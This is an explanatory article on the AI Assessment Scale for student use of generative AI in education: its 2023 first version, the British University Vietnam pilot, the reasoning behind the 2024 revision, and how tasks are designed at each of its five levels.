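# The 2024 Revision of the AI Assessment Scale by Mike Perkins, Jasper Roe and Leon Furze

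## The first AI Assessment Scale, 2023 to mid-2024

The AI Assessment Scale (AIAS) is a five-level framework for deciding how students may use generative AI in an assessed task. A teacher picks a level, from no AI to free use, and tells the class what that level permits. Mike Perkins, Leon Furze, Jasper Roe and Jason MacVaugh released the scale in December 2023, and schools and universities in several countries soon adapted it. Perkins and his colleagues replaced it in August 2024 with a revised version based on a different view of what such a scale can do. They did so in large part because teachers often could not check whether students had followed the first version's rules, even though students could easily understand them.

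Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio, video or code on request. OpenAI released the best known of them, the chatbot ChatGPT, in November 2022, and by early 2023 teachers could no longer be sure who had written a take-home essay. Many institutions responded with bans and supervised exams. AACRAO, an American association of university registrars, reported that the Group of Eight, an association of Australia's leading research universities, planned more supervision and more pen-and-paper testing for 2023. New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks and devices in January 2023 and lifted the block in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Public Schools Allow ChatGPT Use After ‘Knee-Jerk’ Ban* (2023). The schools chancellor, David Banks, wrote in Chalkbeat, an education news site, that "knee-jerk fear" had made the city overlook what the technology could offer.

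Two terms from assessment research are useful for judging these responses. Assessment validity is how well a result shows what the student knows and can do. Assessment security is how well the conditions of a task prevent or reveal unauthorized help. Phillip Dawson, in *Assessment security*, divides security into authentication (assurance that the student did the work) and control of the circumstances in which the student did it. A task can be secure without being valid, or the reverse. Lodge (2024), in *The evolving risk to academic integrity posed by generative artificial intelligence*, gives the example of teacher training, where an exam is secure but mostly tests recall, while the trainers want to know whether a future teacher makes good decisions in a classroom. A take-home essay may test the right skill but still prove little if a chatbot could have written it. Dawson, Margaret Bearman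 and colleagues argued in *Validity matters more than cheating* (2024) that educators should treat cheating as part of the larger problem of validity.

### From a blog post to Version 1

The scale began as an attempt to find a middle ground between banning AI and allowing its unrestricted use. In March 2023 Furze, a doctoral student at Deakin University and former head of English at a secondary school, discussed the problem with education staff at Edith Cowan University in Perth. News of the return to pen and paper had prompted the conversation. The scale started with three levels (no AI, some AI and full AI), which Furze then expanded to five.

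Furze (2023) published his scale on his blog on 29 April, in *The AI Assessment Scale*. Its levels followed the stages of writing an essay: no AI, brainstorming, outlining, feedback and editing, and full AI. A teacher could also mix levels within one assignment, for example by having students brainstorm by hand, refine the ideas with a chatbot, and then write the outline by hand in class. Furze said he meant the scale as a starting point for discussion and perhaps a line on the task sheet, not as a way to "catch" cheats. The lowest level did include some security, however, because he defined "no AI" as work done under supervision, by hand or in exam conditions.

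Meanwhile British University Vietnam (BUV), a private university in Hanoi, was looking for a policy on AI. Perkins, who now heads its Centre for Research and Innovation, described what happened in *A Practical Framework for Ethical AI Integration in Assessment* (2025), a Teaching in Higher Ed podcast interview. His dean, MacVaugh, asked him to come up with something, and senior managers who remembered schools banning the internet did not want to repeat the mistake. Perkins came across Furze's scale and contacted Furze and Roe, a specialist in language teaching and linguistics then at James Cook University Singapore.

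The BUV team argued over how many levels the scale should have. Some wanted many, to cover the many uses of AI, while others wanted few, because students had to understand the rules and most were studying in a second language. The team kept five levels but changed what they covered. They merged brainstorming and outlining into one level, moved editing down a level, and created a new fourth level in which students used AI for part of a task and then criticised its output.

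*Navigating the generative AI era* (Perkins, Furze and colleagues, 2023) presented the first version of the scale. The paper appeared as a preprint on 12 December 2023 and in a peer-reviewed journal in April 2024. Perkins is its first and corresponding author, and Furze calls him the lead author.

In December 2023, Furze announced what is now called Version 1 in a post titled *The AI Assessment Scale*, which has the same main title as the April post. The December post's original address contains the words "version-2", but Furze later renumbered the series, and the April scale became Version 0.

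### The five levels and their rules

*The AI Assessment Scale (AIAS)*, the journal paper by Perkins, Furze and colleagues (2024), gave each level a description and a rule addressed to the student.

| Level | Permitted use of AI | Rule for the student |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No AI | None | Do not use AI at any point |
| 2. AI-assisted idea generation and structuring | Brainstorming, outlines, ideas for improving the work | No AI content in the final submission |
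| 3. AI-assisted editing | Improving the clarity or quality of the student's own work | Create no new content with AI, and attach the original, AI-free work as an appendix |
| 4. AI task completion, human evaluation | Completing specified parts of the task, which the student then discusses | Cite all content that AI created |
| 5. Full AI | Use throughout, as a "co-pilot" | No need to say which content came from AI |

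Each level was meant to include the permissions of the levels below it, so a student working at Level 3 could also use AI for the planning that Level 2 allowed. Perkins and his co-authors called Level 3 a stop-gap, a way to keep using a traditional assignment until the teacher had time to redesign it.

At Level 1, a teacher could check that students followed the rules only by watching them work. Perkins and colleagues therefore recommended supervising these tasks or keeping the level for low-stakes practice work. Furze's blog post had made supervision part of the definition of Level 1, but the new definition left it out, so a teacher could set an essay as homework, label it "No AI" and still follow the wording of the scale.

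Level 2 was harder still, because it allowed AI in only part of a process that the teacher never saw. Students could ask a chatbot for an outline but had to write the essay themselves, and an essay that broke this rule might look much the same as one that followed it. AI detection software could not establish whether a student had broken the rule. Furze had already written in December 2023 that such software was not accurate enough for decisions about misconduct.

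The appendix at Level 3 let the teacher compare the student's draft with the edited text, but the student supplied both and could have asked a chatbot for a clumsy draft and then a polished one. In *The AI Assessment Scale Revisited*, Perkins, Roe and Furze (2024) later dropped the appendix requirement and conceded that current detection methods could not reliably verify such submissions. At Level 4, a teacher could see whether the student had discussed the AI's output, but could not tell whether the citations were complete or whether a chatbot had also written the discussion. Only Level 5 avoided the problem, because it set no limit on AI use.

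The authors knew some of this from the start. In the April 2024 paper, they admitted that students could still disguise AI use and claim the work as their own, and they advised teachers to address misuse through marking criteria rather than misconduct charges. The rules could clarify for honest students what AI use was allowed. This was useful in 2023, when many students had no guidance at all, but it did not make assessments more secure.

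### The pilot at British University Vietnam

The main evidence for Version 1 comes from BUV itself. In *The AI Assessment Scale (AIAS) in action*, Furze, Perkins and colleagues (2024) compared results there before and after the university adopted the scale. BUV has about 2,500 students and teaches a British curriculum in English. In January 2023 it told students that they could not use generative AI in written work, and it began using Turnitin's AI detector as one piece of evidence in misconduct cases. It soon issued hundreds of penalties. The university designed its version of the scale in August, approved it in September and introduced it in October, at the start of the academic year.

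BUV restricted teachers' choice of level. It reserved Level 1 for exams, live demonstrations of skill and assessments set by professional bodies. Level 2 was mainly for English-language programmes. Level 3 became the standard for take-home work because it required the least redesign, although its rule was among the hardest to check. The university encouraged staff to move to Levels 4 and 5, where students had less to gain from misuse.

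| Semester starting | AI policy | Submissions | AI misconduct cases | Share of submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Ban | 1,722 | 112 | 6.50% |
| April 2023 | Ban | 5,255 | 86 | 1.64% |
| July 2023 | Ban; scale in preparation | 1,576 | 4 | 0.25% |
| October 2023 | Scale in use | 3,996 | 0 | 0.00% |
| January 2024 | Scale in use | 4,159 | 4 | 0.10% |

Nearly all of the fall came before October 2023. The rate dropped from 6.50% to 0.25% under the ban, and Furze and colleagues attribute this earlier decline to students' growing awareness that they might be penalised. The only change that could be credited to the scale is a drop from four cases to none, and there were four cases again in the next semester.

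This small change is hard to interpret because the university had redefined what counted as a misconduct case. AI editing was now allowed in most take-home work, and when a student went beyond the permitted use, staff could lower the mark without reporting misconduct. The paper acknowledges that the new policy probably reduced the number of reports, and that some students may have switched to forms of cheating that are harder to spot.

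Furze and colleagues also suggest that access to AI may have reduced older kinds of misconduct, such as copying. Their counts give this little support. Subtracting the AI cases from all detected cases leaves 33 others in January 2023, then 13, 3, 1 and, in January 2024, 20. As a share of submissions the last figure is about 0.5%, well below the 1.9% of a year earlier but higher than in April or July 2023, before the scale existed. (For every semester after the first, the percentage printed in the paper for all misconduct does not match its own counts. For April 2023 it gives 11.57%, where 99 cases in 5,255 submissions make 1.9%.)

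The results on attainment look more impressive. Mean grades rose by 5.9% between the October 2022 and October 2023 semesters, and module pass rates by 33.3%. But ChatGPT came out partway through the earlier semester, so the comparison also covers a year in which students everywhere learned to use it. It is also unclear from grades alone why marks improved. The authors suggest that AI helped second-language students express ideas they already had. Alternatively, the marks may have included some of the chatbot's work, which would make them less valid as evidence of what the students could do.

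BUV released only assessment papers that complied with the new policy, so there was no comparison group, such as a set of modules that kept the old rules for another semester. Furze and colleagues say that, without a control group, crediting the scale with the fall in misconduct "remains speculative". The pilot shows that a university could introduce the scale across all its courses within a few months, and that some staff redesigned their assignments. It does not show that the scale reduced cheating or improved learning. By December 2024, Perkins and colleagues were nevertheless citing the pilot as a demonstration that the first version had done both, but the data do not support that claim.

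### How schools and universities used it

Institutions began using the scale without waiting for evidence. Furze's *The AI Assessment Scale in Action*, published in May 2024, collected adaptations from the United States, Canada, Spain, the Netherlands and Australia. Several were translations, while others changed the scale itself. One educator added a category for AI as a study tool, another added "situational" as an option, and a third turned the idea into short labels for declaring AI use, modelled on Creative Commons licences. Flinders University's *AI Assessment Scale* added notes on how academics could assess learning at each level. University of Colorado Boulder's *AI Assessment Scale* supplied sample instructions for students and ideas for tasks. By the end of 2024, Perkins, Roe and Furze knew of users in more than a dozen countries.

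Perkins and colleagues had intended Version 1 to make teachers rethink their assignments, but much of this use did not go that far. It was quicker to keep an assignment and add a level to the task sheet, and they later acknowledged that some users had made only superficial changes. At the University of Southern Queensland, the limited use was deliberate. According to *Data-driven assessment reform*, staff there used levels adapted from the AIAS as a short-term measure within existing courses while they planned a slower reform that would combine secure and open assessments across whole programmes.

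Some people read the five levels as quotas. Furze (2024), in *Updating the AI Assessment Scale*, describes an impression that each level allowed a certain percentage of AI use, such as 25% at Level 2 and 30% at Level 3. He does not name any institution that adopted such figures, so it is unclear how widely they were used. Nothing in Version 1 supports this reading. The levels separate kinds of activity, such as planning and editing, and a student can follow a chatbot's entire plan without copying any of its text. BUV had already had a similar problem with percentages. Its staff could see what share of an essay Turnitin's software attributed to AI, but were not confident about what share would break the rules.

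The best-known official mention came in August 2024 from the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), which regulates Australia's universities. Furze wrote that the agency had promoted the scale as a tool for transparency. The mention appears in the short guide by Jason Lodge of the University of Queensland that contains the teacher-training example, and its support for the scale is modest. Lodge lists the AIAS as one of three example frameworks under his advice to be transparent about AI use. The other two are a multi-lane approach from UNSW Sydney and the University of Sydney's two-lane approach, which divides assessments into supervised ones and ones where teachers assume that students may use any AI. Lodge includes the frameworks on the grounds that an institution has to state its limits before it can enforce them. He does not suggest that any of the three would enforce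 those limits, and he warns against relying on AI detectors. He offered this advice as a stopgap while universities worked on the larger redesign of their assessments.

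## Why the 2024 revision does not try to enforce limits on AI use

Less than three weeks before the revised scale came out, its inventor, Leon Furze, wrote that neither the scale nor any other framework or technology could prevent cheating. His example in *Can the AI Assessment Scale stop students “cheating” with AI?* (Furze, 2024) was Level 2 of the scale, which allowed AI for planning but not for writing.

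The revision starts from this admission. Its argument runs as follows:

1. When students work unsupervised, a teacher cannot reliably tell whether or how they used AI.
2. A student who may use AI for one part of a task can therefore use it for the rest, and the teacher will probably not find out.
3. A rule that allows AI for planning but not for writing is therefore no more secure than a rule that allows AI for everything.
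4. Security is possible only at Level 1, where students work under supervision without AI. Validity is possible at every level, provided that the teacher designs a task whose result does not depend on students obeying a limit.

Furze wrote in his 28 August 2024 post announcing the new version that permitting any use of AI "effectively permits all use". He added that the distinctions between the old Levels 2, 3, 4 and even 5 were "somewhat arbitrary".

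Suppose two students, Anna and Ben, have a week to write a history essay at home, and the task sheet allows AI for planning only. Both ask a chatbot for an outline. Anna then closes the chatbot and writes 1,500 words herself. Ben asks the chatbot for the 1,500 words, changes some sentences and hands them in. Both essays are competent, and the teacher gives each 68%. That mark should show that a student can construct and write a historical argument, but it does so only for Anna. Because the teacher does not know which student kept the rule, she cannot rely on either mark, including Anna's.

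The slogan is slightly misleading, though, because Ben had the opportunity to write with AI but never had permission. He would have had the same opportunity under a total ban, so the problem is the lack of supervision, not the permission to plan with AI. A supervising teacher could enforce a partial limit by giving the class half an hour with a chatbot in a computer room, then switching off the machines and having everyone write by hand. Furze's claim that security is possible only at Level 1 is therefore too strong, unless it refers only to unsupervised work.

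### How much depends on detection

The argument depends on its first premise, that teachers cannot detect AI use. In the Version 1 preprint of December 2023, Perkins and colleagues cited research showing that students could easily evade detectors, and raised the concern that detectors might wrongly flag people writing in a second language. A year later, in *The AI Assessment Scale Revisited*, they called detection "impossible", a stronger claim than studies of error rates can establish. They also kept a small role for detectors, as a way to show students how AI had affected their writing style.

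The studies behind this premise date from 2023 and 2024. They tested the detectors and chatbots of that time, so their error rates are a poor guide to detectors or chatbots in 2026. But some of the difficulty does not depend on the accuracy of any one product. The University of Sydney's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* (2024, last revised April 2026) still rules out reliable or fair detection, because some students have newer AI models than others, some know how to rework the output, and some can pay another person to do so. These are reasons to expect evasion, but they do not show how often it succeeds.

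A much better detector would weaken the argument in Ben's case, because he pasted in a chatbot's text, which the rule forbade. It would be less help in catching a student who took the chatbot's whole line of reasoning and rewrote every sentence. It would not help enforce a rule that allowed AI drafting only in moderation, because it would flag permitted and forbidden passages alike.

Even a fairly good detector can flag students who followed the rules and miss students who broke them. Suppose that 30 students in a class of 100 break the planning-only rule, and that the software flags 20 of them along with 7 of the 70 who obeyed it. About a quarter of the 27 flagged students are then innocent, and 10 of the 73 students the software did not flag broke the rule. Dawson, Bearman and colleagues argue in *Validity matters more than cheating* that detection software may catch some breaches but may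 also give assessors false confidence about everyone else.

### Validity in place of enforcement

Furze credits much of the revision's thinking on security to *Validity matters more than cheating*, which came out the day before his August post on cheating, and to related work by TEQSA and Deakin University's assessment research centre. In the paper, Dawson and his co-authors argue that, apart from the moral objection, cheating is harmful because a university ends up certifying abilities that a graduate may not have. An assessment that excludes capable students, for instance because its anti-cheating software does not work for them, does the same kind of damage even if no one cheats.

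Institutions should therefore not set rules that students are likely to break. Such rules reduce validity, because assessors then judge the work as if everyone had obeyed. Dawson and his co-authors apply this to AI, arguing that assessments that depend on students not using it, but cannot prevent them from doing so, are "not particularly useful for high-stakes assessment of learning". On this view, the main fault in the history essay case lies with the task. If the teacher discovered what Ben had done, giving him no credit would be ordinary assessment and need not be a punishment, since the essay is not evidence of his ability.

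Unenforceable rules still have some effect. Furze compares a planning-only limit to an honour code in *AIAS*, a blog post about the new design from the week after the launch. Dawson and his co-authors cite strong evidence that honour codes, in which students promise not to cheat, are associated with lower rates of cheating, but the reductions are very small. A planning-only rule may therefore influence a few students, which is useful in a practice task but far too small an effect to rely on when awarding a degree.

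The revision goes further than its main source in two ways. Dawson and his co-authors do not argue that permitting some AI use permits all of it, and they are less confident about supervision. They cite research that found students cheated with outside help more in exams than in assignments. They treat validity as a case that an institution builds from several kinds of task at different times, because any single task has weaknesses. So Level 1 makes security possible but does not guarantee it.

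The claim that validity is possible at every level also needs qualifying, because a level that is valid for some learning outcomes may not be valid for others. If a course must certify that students can write without help, a task that lets them use a chatbot cannot show this. Perkins and colleagues accept this point, and their example for Level 1 is a writing course where teachers cannot judge students' control of sentence structure and rhetoric if the students have access to AI.

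### The two-lane approach

The University of Sydney drew a simpler conclusion from the same facts and divided assessments into two lanes. Danny Liu and Adam Bridgeman described the approach in 2023 in *What to do about assessments if we can’t out-design or out-run AI?*. Lane 1 consists of live, supervised assessments that check whether students have met the learning outcomes, such as oral exams, in-class tasks and a small number of written exams. Lane 2 consists of all other assessments, where students learn through the task and may work with AI. In one of the university's examples, marketing students use AI for market research and campaign images, document and critique its output, and present the result. They then defend their analysis in a live question session, which belongs to lane 1.

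Liu and Bridgeman wrote that they did "not foresee a viable middle ground between the two lanes." Teachers had to assume that students might well use AI in any task outside lane 1. This is close to Furze's slogan, but the AIAS sorts assessments by how much AI students may use, while the two lanes sort them by whether students are supervised. Lane 1 can include AI. The University of Sydney's FAQ gives the example of an architecture student who uses an image generator in a supervised mock meeting with a client. The university also allows restricted AI use in lane 1, so the half hour in the computer room would fit there, while the revised AIAS has no obvious place for it.

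Sydney did not apply its principle consistently at first. The 2023 guidance told course coordinators to work out "what level of AI usage is appropriate" and tell students. Its sample wording let students use AI to find and summarise articles but required them to incorporate the scholarship themselves, which nobody could check. For the first semester of 2025, the university still let coordinators choose "unsecured assessment – no AI", though it admitted that coordinators could not enforce this.

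Liu's objection to scales was firmer. In April 2024, he argued in the University of Sydney's *Menus, not traffic lights* that neither a red nor a yellow light is valid for unsupervised work, which leaves only green. He proposed a menu of uses instead, from brainstorming to editing, from which teachers recommend what will help students learn in a given task without forbidding the rest. In his November slides, *Five key areas of action on generative AI and assessment*, Liu (2024) listed four levels of AI use much like those of the AIAS, without naming it. He put the questions "How do you know?" and "How do you restrict?" beside them.

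Perkins and colleagues replied to Liu and Bridgeman in December 2024. They accepted that teachers cannot control AI use in unsupervised settings, but said the AIAS was meant to give teachers and students a way to talk about appropriate use and to prompt teachers to redesign the task for the level they chose. They also argued that, while the technology was new, several levels would be clearer than a broad and possibly ambiguous choice between two lanes.

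Perkins and colleagues do not dispute Liu and Bridgeman's claim about what a teacher can secure, so their answer is mostly a concession. They still have a reasonable case that the AIAS offers useful guidance, since "Use AI as relevant" is not much help to a first-year student or to a teacher who has never used a chatbot. But Liu's menu also offers guidance, without wording that students may take for a limit. Perkins and colleagues give no evidence that students find five levels clearer than two lanes and a menu.

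The case for redesign is stronger, because a teacher can use a level to design a specific task, such as one that assesses the planning itself. If the redesign succeeds, though, Liu and Bridgeman would place the task in lane 2. Levels 2 to 5 then subdivide lane 2 rather than form a middle ground. Some institutions already combine the frameworks. Furze mentions an adaptation at UNSW Sydney and, in a later post, another at Chevalier College, a school in New South Wales.

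The two-lane approach also addresses Ben's case, which the AIAS does not. The University of Sydney warns that students who bypass the learning in lane 2 will fail the supervised assessments later. The AIAS lets teachers choose a level for each task and does not require a supervised task at any point in a course.

### Colours and layout

The most visible changes follow from the same argument. Version 1 ran from red at Level 1 through three shades of yellow and amber to green at Level 5. Readers took red to mean stop and green to mean go, which suggested that someone could enforce a ban on AI. Furze wanted them to see "No AI" instead as a decision about what students need to learn at that moment.

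The sequence also seemed to rank the levels, as if more AI were better or editing were a higher skill than brainstorming. In *Comprehensive AI Assessment Framework*, an adaptation of the AIAS from Middle East Technical University in Ankara, Kılınç (2024) criticised the colours a month before the revision. He wrote that red could imply a ban and green could imply success, and he proposed a gradient of blues. Furze replied "We agree" to Liu, who had also criticised traffic lights, including those with intermediate shades.

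A blue gradient avoids suggesting stop and go, but it still suggests a progression from less to more. Furze said he rejected gradients because partially sighted readers may not be able to tell neighbouring shades apart, and some had found that the three middle levels of Version 1 blended together. He and his co-authors chose five distinct pastels, which he called "bubble gum" colours. Perkins and Roe had already used a pastel palette in a version of the scale for teaching academic English. The team checked the new colours with Adobe's accessibility tools and a small test program they made using the chatbot Claude. They also asked colour-blind and partially sighted people whether they could read the text and distinguish the levels, though Furze does not report how many.

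The team also drew the scale as a circle, so that no level sits at the top, but they kept the table and the numbered levels. Liu's November slides include the complaint that "lights and scales and numbers" all imply a linear progression, which changing the colours does not address. Perkins and colleagues still refer to lower levels and a highest level. They also see a legitimate use for traffic lights with younger pupils, who may need simple signals and whose teachers can more often watch them work.

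### Did Version 1 try to limit AI use?

In his post on the colours, Furze wrote that the AIAS "never was a tool designed to stop or limit the use of AI". This claim has some support, since he had said from the beginning that the scale was not for catching cheats.

But every level of Version 1 except Level 5 did set limits. In the December 2023 preprint, Perkins and colleagues also wrote that the scale might help academics judge whether students had misused AI, and that it might reduce both intentional and unintentional misconduct. The traffic light comparison was their own, since they described the original three-part idea as "a traffic light system". Furze's statement is fair if it means that the scale was not designed to detect or physically prevent AI use, but wrong if it means that the scale was never meant to limit AI use.

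Furze says in the same post that he cannot speak for his co-authors, and his posts go further than their joint paper. In *How I use the AI Assessment Scale*, he later attributed to Version 2 the claim that permitting any AI use, from Level 2 to Level 5, permits all use, but that wording comes from his launch post. In the December 2024 preprint, Perkins and colleagues make the point more cautiously and one level at a time. They concede that a strict line between planning and later work at Level 2 "may not be technically feasible", and they call attempts to confine AI to surface editing at Level 3 impractical. Yet in introducing Level 5 they describe the earlier levels as concerned with "controlling, channelling, or strategically deploying AI", which is hard to reconcile with a scale that does not control anything above Level 1.

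Some readers still see the scale as a set of permissions. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026), a proposal for disclosing AI use in scholarly writing, describes the AIAS as defining "levels of permitted AI use" and focusing on what students may do.

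## The five revised levels and how a task is designed for each

Version 2 still has five levels, but only "No AI" kept both its name and its number. The graphic that Furze and his co-authors released in August 2024 gives each level a description and an instruction to the student.

| Level | Version 1 | Version 2 | Instruction to the student in Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No AI | No AI | "You must not use AI at any point during the assessment" |
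| 2 | AI-assisted idea generation and structuring | AI Planning | Use AI for planning, developing ideas and research, and show how the ideas developed |
| 3 | AI-assisted editing | AI Collaboration | Use AI for specific tasks such as drafting, and "critically evaluate and modify" its output |
| 4 | AI task completion, human evaluation | Full AI | Use AI "extensively throughout your work", freely or as the task directs |
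| 5 | Full AI | AI Exploration | "use AI creatively to solve the task", perhaps designing the approach with the teacher |

In the December 2024 preprint, Perkins and colleagues use longer names for Level 2 ("AI-Assisted Planning") and Level 3 ("AI-Assisted Task Completion").

Perkins, Roe and Furze removed the old Level 4, in which AI completed part of a task and the student evaluated the result. They moved "Full AI" from Level 5 to Level 4 and made "AI Exploration" the new Level 5. They describe "AI Exploration" as an additional level, but the total stayed at five because they also removed one.

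Furze attributes the renumbering to changes in the technology. By August 2024, people could use GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for free, and image, audio and video generators had improved quickly. He does not say why better models would make the old Level 4 redundant. Much of that level survives in the new Level 3, where students may have AI draft text but must evaluate and modify what they use.

### Level 1: supervision and assistive technology

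Version 2 makes "a controlled environment" part of the definition of Level 1, so homework can no longer be labelled "No AI". Perkins and colleagues made the change after teachers told them that simply declaring a task AI-free no longer worked. The teacher now has to supervise the work, remove access to digital technology, and have a reason for wanting to see what students can do unaided.

In the preprint's example of a writing course that assesses grammar and sentence structure, students write by hand under supervision. Those who need assistive technology get a scribe or a simple word processor, such as an e-ink tablet with a keyboard.

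Perkins and colleagues want teachers to distinguish AI that would undermine the assessment from technology that lets a disabled student take part, but they give no general rule for doing so. Whether a tool is acceptable depends on the skill being assessed. Dictation software that corrects grammar would be harmless in a history test, but in a grammar test it would do part of the student's work. A scribe in the grammar test would also have to write down each sentence exactly as the student dictated it.

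Supervision is harder to arrange for online and distance courses, and Perkins and colleagues suggest that another level may better suit some of these courses' learning outcomes. They also expect that institutions may soon be unable to create a fully controlled setting at all. Idaho Pressbooks' *AI Policy Frameworks and the AI Assessment Scale*, a chapter in an open textbook for college teachers, includes Stefan Bauschard's example of a student wearing Meta's smart glasses in a classroom that has banned phones. In *Beyond Scales*, Furze (2026) also expects wearable AI to weaken the conditions that secure assessment depends on.

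### Level 2: the storyboard and the film

Version 2 drops the old ban on AI content in the final submission, and students are asked to show how they developed their ideas. Perkins and colleagues think it is not enough to write "only for planning" on a traditional assignment. The teacher has to make the planning part of what students hand in and are marked on.

Their example comes from a film course in which students make a documentary worth 75% of the unit grade. For the other 25%, they first submit a plan and a storyboard, which shows the film shot by shot in pictures. The teacher sets the storyboard at Level 2 and shows students how to use chatbots for research, image generators to turn sketches into frames, and video generators to animate them. The teacher marks elements such as storyboarding conventions, the sequence of shots and pace. According to Perkins and colleagues, the teacher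 can validly judge how well students plan a sequence whether or not they used AI.

A student, Mai, is planning a film about a fish market. She sketches the boats coming in, then hands gutting fish, then an interview with a stallholder, which she holds back until viewers have seen the work. An image generator turns her rough sketches into clean frames, while her classmate Tom draws his in pencil. Both students decided for themselves what to show, in what order and for how long. The teacher is marking those decisions, not the quality of the pictures, and so can compare the storyboards fairly even though Mai's pictures look better.

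The judgement fails when AI makes the decisions that earn the marks. Leo, a third student, asks a chatbot for a twenty-shot plan with timings and has an image generator draw it. Level 2 does not clearly forbid this, since it lets students use AI for planning. Leo's storyboard may be as good as Mai's, but it is not evidence that he can plan a sequence, and nothing in the example would help the teacher tell the two apart. She could add a short conversation in which she tells each student that the interview has been cancelled and asks for a new sequence on the spot.

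The film offers some protection, because Leo may struggle to shoot from a plan he does not understand. The weighting also limits how much the chatbot can raise his grade. If he gets 50 for the film and 80 for the chatbot's storyboard, instead of the 50 his own would have earned, his overall grade is 57.5 instead of 50. If the storyboard were worth the whole grade, he would gain 30 points. But a low weighting does not make the storyboard mark valid. Perkins and colleagues also do not set a level for the film, and a video generator could produce parts of it.

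The marking criteria can also spoil the comparison. Marks for attractive images would reward Mai for her software. Perkins and colleagues say that teachers may also assess how students used AI, but Tom could not earn those marks, so the judgement would work only for students who used AI. Furze later advised against such criteria below Level 5 unless AI is part of the syllabus, partly because some students object to AI on moral grounds.

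Version 2.1 of the scale, a 2026 update, turned the principle behind the storyboard into the definition of Level 2. According to Idaho Pressbooks' summary, the teacher assesses the quality of the planning and idea development whether or not the student used AI.

### Level 3: drafting with AI

At Level 3, students may now use AI to draft text as well as edit it, and they no longer have to attach their original, AI-free work in an appendix. Perkins and colleagues do not want document-tracking software to replace the appendix, because determined students can get around the software. They also think requiring proof of authorship is unfair, since students who have paid models, or who are better at blending AI text into their own, can more easily appear to have worked alone.

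The teacher's task is to develop and assess students' judgement. Perkins and colleagues warn of an "illusion of finality", the tendency to accept AI text as complete and authoritative. To resist it, students need enough subject knowledge to find errors and biases, and practice in keeping their own voice.

In the preprint's example, science students run an experiment, collect the data and then use AI for the write-up. They may use it to edit their prose, analyse the data, or turn existing reports into a style guide for their own writing. The teacher shows them how to do this appropriately. But the example has no marking criteria, so it is unclear how the teacher would know whether a student had evaluated the AI's output. A student could paste the data into a chatbot and submit its interpretation unread. The teacher could ask students to find a weakness in the chatbot's analysis and explain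 it using their lab notes, though a chatbot could help with that too unless the students did it live.

In a more detailed example from Idaho Pressbooks, business students revise an email to a client. They submit their original draft, a summary of the AI feedback, the revised email and a note on which suggestions they accepted or rejected. The teacher can mark the note as evidence of the students' judgement. However, the original draft is as hard to verify as the old appendix was.

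Version 2.1 adds a stricter design condition for Level 3, that AI alone should not be able to meet the required standard. A teacher can test this by giving the task to an AI system and marking the result, but would have to repeat the test whenever the systems improve. The same textbook chapter warns that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, can now complete entire course assignments.

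### Level 4: full use and unequal access

At Level 4, students may use AI for any part of the task, and the task may require them to. Version 2 puts more weight than Version 1 did on how well students direct the AI. Perkins and colleagues think this level allows projects that students could not realistically finish alone in the time available, including video and other media. The teacher needs a task in which subject knowledge and good direction make a visible difference to the result.

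Their example is a third-year computer science course. The university gives students access to current AI coding tools, such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor, and teachers show them how to use these. Students may also use any other AI available to them. They receive marks for designing a solution to the problem and for their use of AI.

Access matters more at this level because a stronger model can improve every part of the work. Perkins and colleagues suggest shared institutional accounts, or tasks that students can complete well with free tools, but concede that neither is perfect. In the computer science example, the university's tools guarantee a minimum for everyone, but a student who pays for a better model may still use it. Restricting everyone to the same tool would be fairer, but the teacher could enforce that only by supervising the work.

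Version 2.1 makes access to AI tools a more pressing problem because it expects students to use AI at Level 4. The task's goal should be one that neither a person nor an AI system could reach alone in the time available, so a student without a suitable tool cannot do the task. *How (not) to use the AIAS* (Furze, 2025) lists guaranteed access to the required tools among the authors' recommendations.

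### Level 5: AI Exploration

At Level 5, students look for new uses of AI in their field, and they may design the assessment together with the teacher. Furze intended this level for technologies that were new or still to come in 2024, such as AI agents, virtual reality and robotics combined with AI. He also wanted to draw on the knowledge of students who know more about AI than their teachers do.

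Perkins and colleagues describe the level as "deliberately futuristic" and accept that some of their ideas may not yet be feasible. Students might simulate social phenomena, generate datasets that do not exist yet, or build systems that adapt to their users. The teacher shares ownership of the work with students instead of setting all its terms. Perkins and colleagues think the level suits advanced undergraduates, postgraduates and some ambitious school projects. An institution might run its own AI models or pay for direct access to commercial ones so that everyone has an equal chance to experiment.

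The boundary between Levels 4 and 5 is not obvious, because a Level 4 task may already involve several media and an ambitious goal. The main differences are novelty and co-design. APS (2025), guidance from the Arlington, Virginia, school district, merged the two into one level, which covers projects such as a historical role-playing game made with AI.

In the preprint's example, students at a specialist arts institution explore how AI can support contemporary dance. Some build a system that gives performers feedback on their posture and movement. Others use machine learning to generate lighting that follows a dancer. The teacher invites speakers who work in dance and AI to help the students refine their ideas. The authors do not explain how the teacher would grade the results.

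One difficulty is deciding whose work to grade. The posture system might combine a student's idea, AI-written code and a visitor's advice. In *Assessing Student-AI Collaboration*, a collection of teaching resources from the University of Virginia, Allison (2025) asks how a teacher can separate the human's contribution from the technology's. A presentation in the collection, *Evaluating humans in the age of AI* by Allison, Hoopes and colleagues, draws on students' views and describes a tension between grading the individual's contribution and grading the collaboration.

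The dance projects are also hard to compare because they have no common product. A teacher could still grade them by the same criteria, such as how well each student defined the problem, tested the system, recorded its failures and explained what the AI contributed. Idaho Pressbooks recommends similar evidence for Level 5, including an experiment plan, notes on the tool's limits and a reflection. The teacher and students would need to agree on the criteria before the work began. Someone who did not help design the project should also mark a sample, because otherwise the teacher would partly be grading her own ideas.

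Markers using such criteria could still disagree about originality. Coarser grades might help, since markers will agree more often on whether a project is complete than on whether it deserves 68% or 74%. Furze describes such a system used by Jason Gulya, an English professor at Berkeley College, whose students earn a "Complete" for each core skill instead of a percentage. But Gulya devised it for writing courses, and Perkins and colleagues offer no evidence on how consistently anyone can grade work at Level 5.

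### Vygotsky and support that stays in place

Perkins and colleagues had discussed the theory behind the scale when they wrote Version 1, but set it out in full only in the December 2024 preprint. They draw on the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn through social interaction and cultural tools such as language. His "zone of proximal development" is the gap between what learners can do alone and what they can do with support. For example, a student who writes clear paragraphs but cannot yet organise an argument might be able to do so with help on the outline. Perkins and colleagues argue that AI can provide such help, and that the levels represent different degrees of it.

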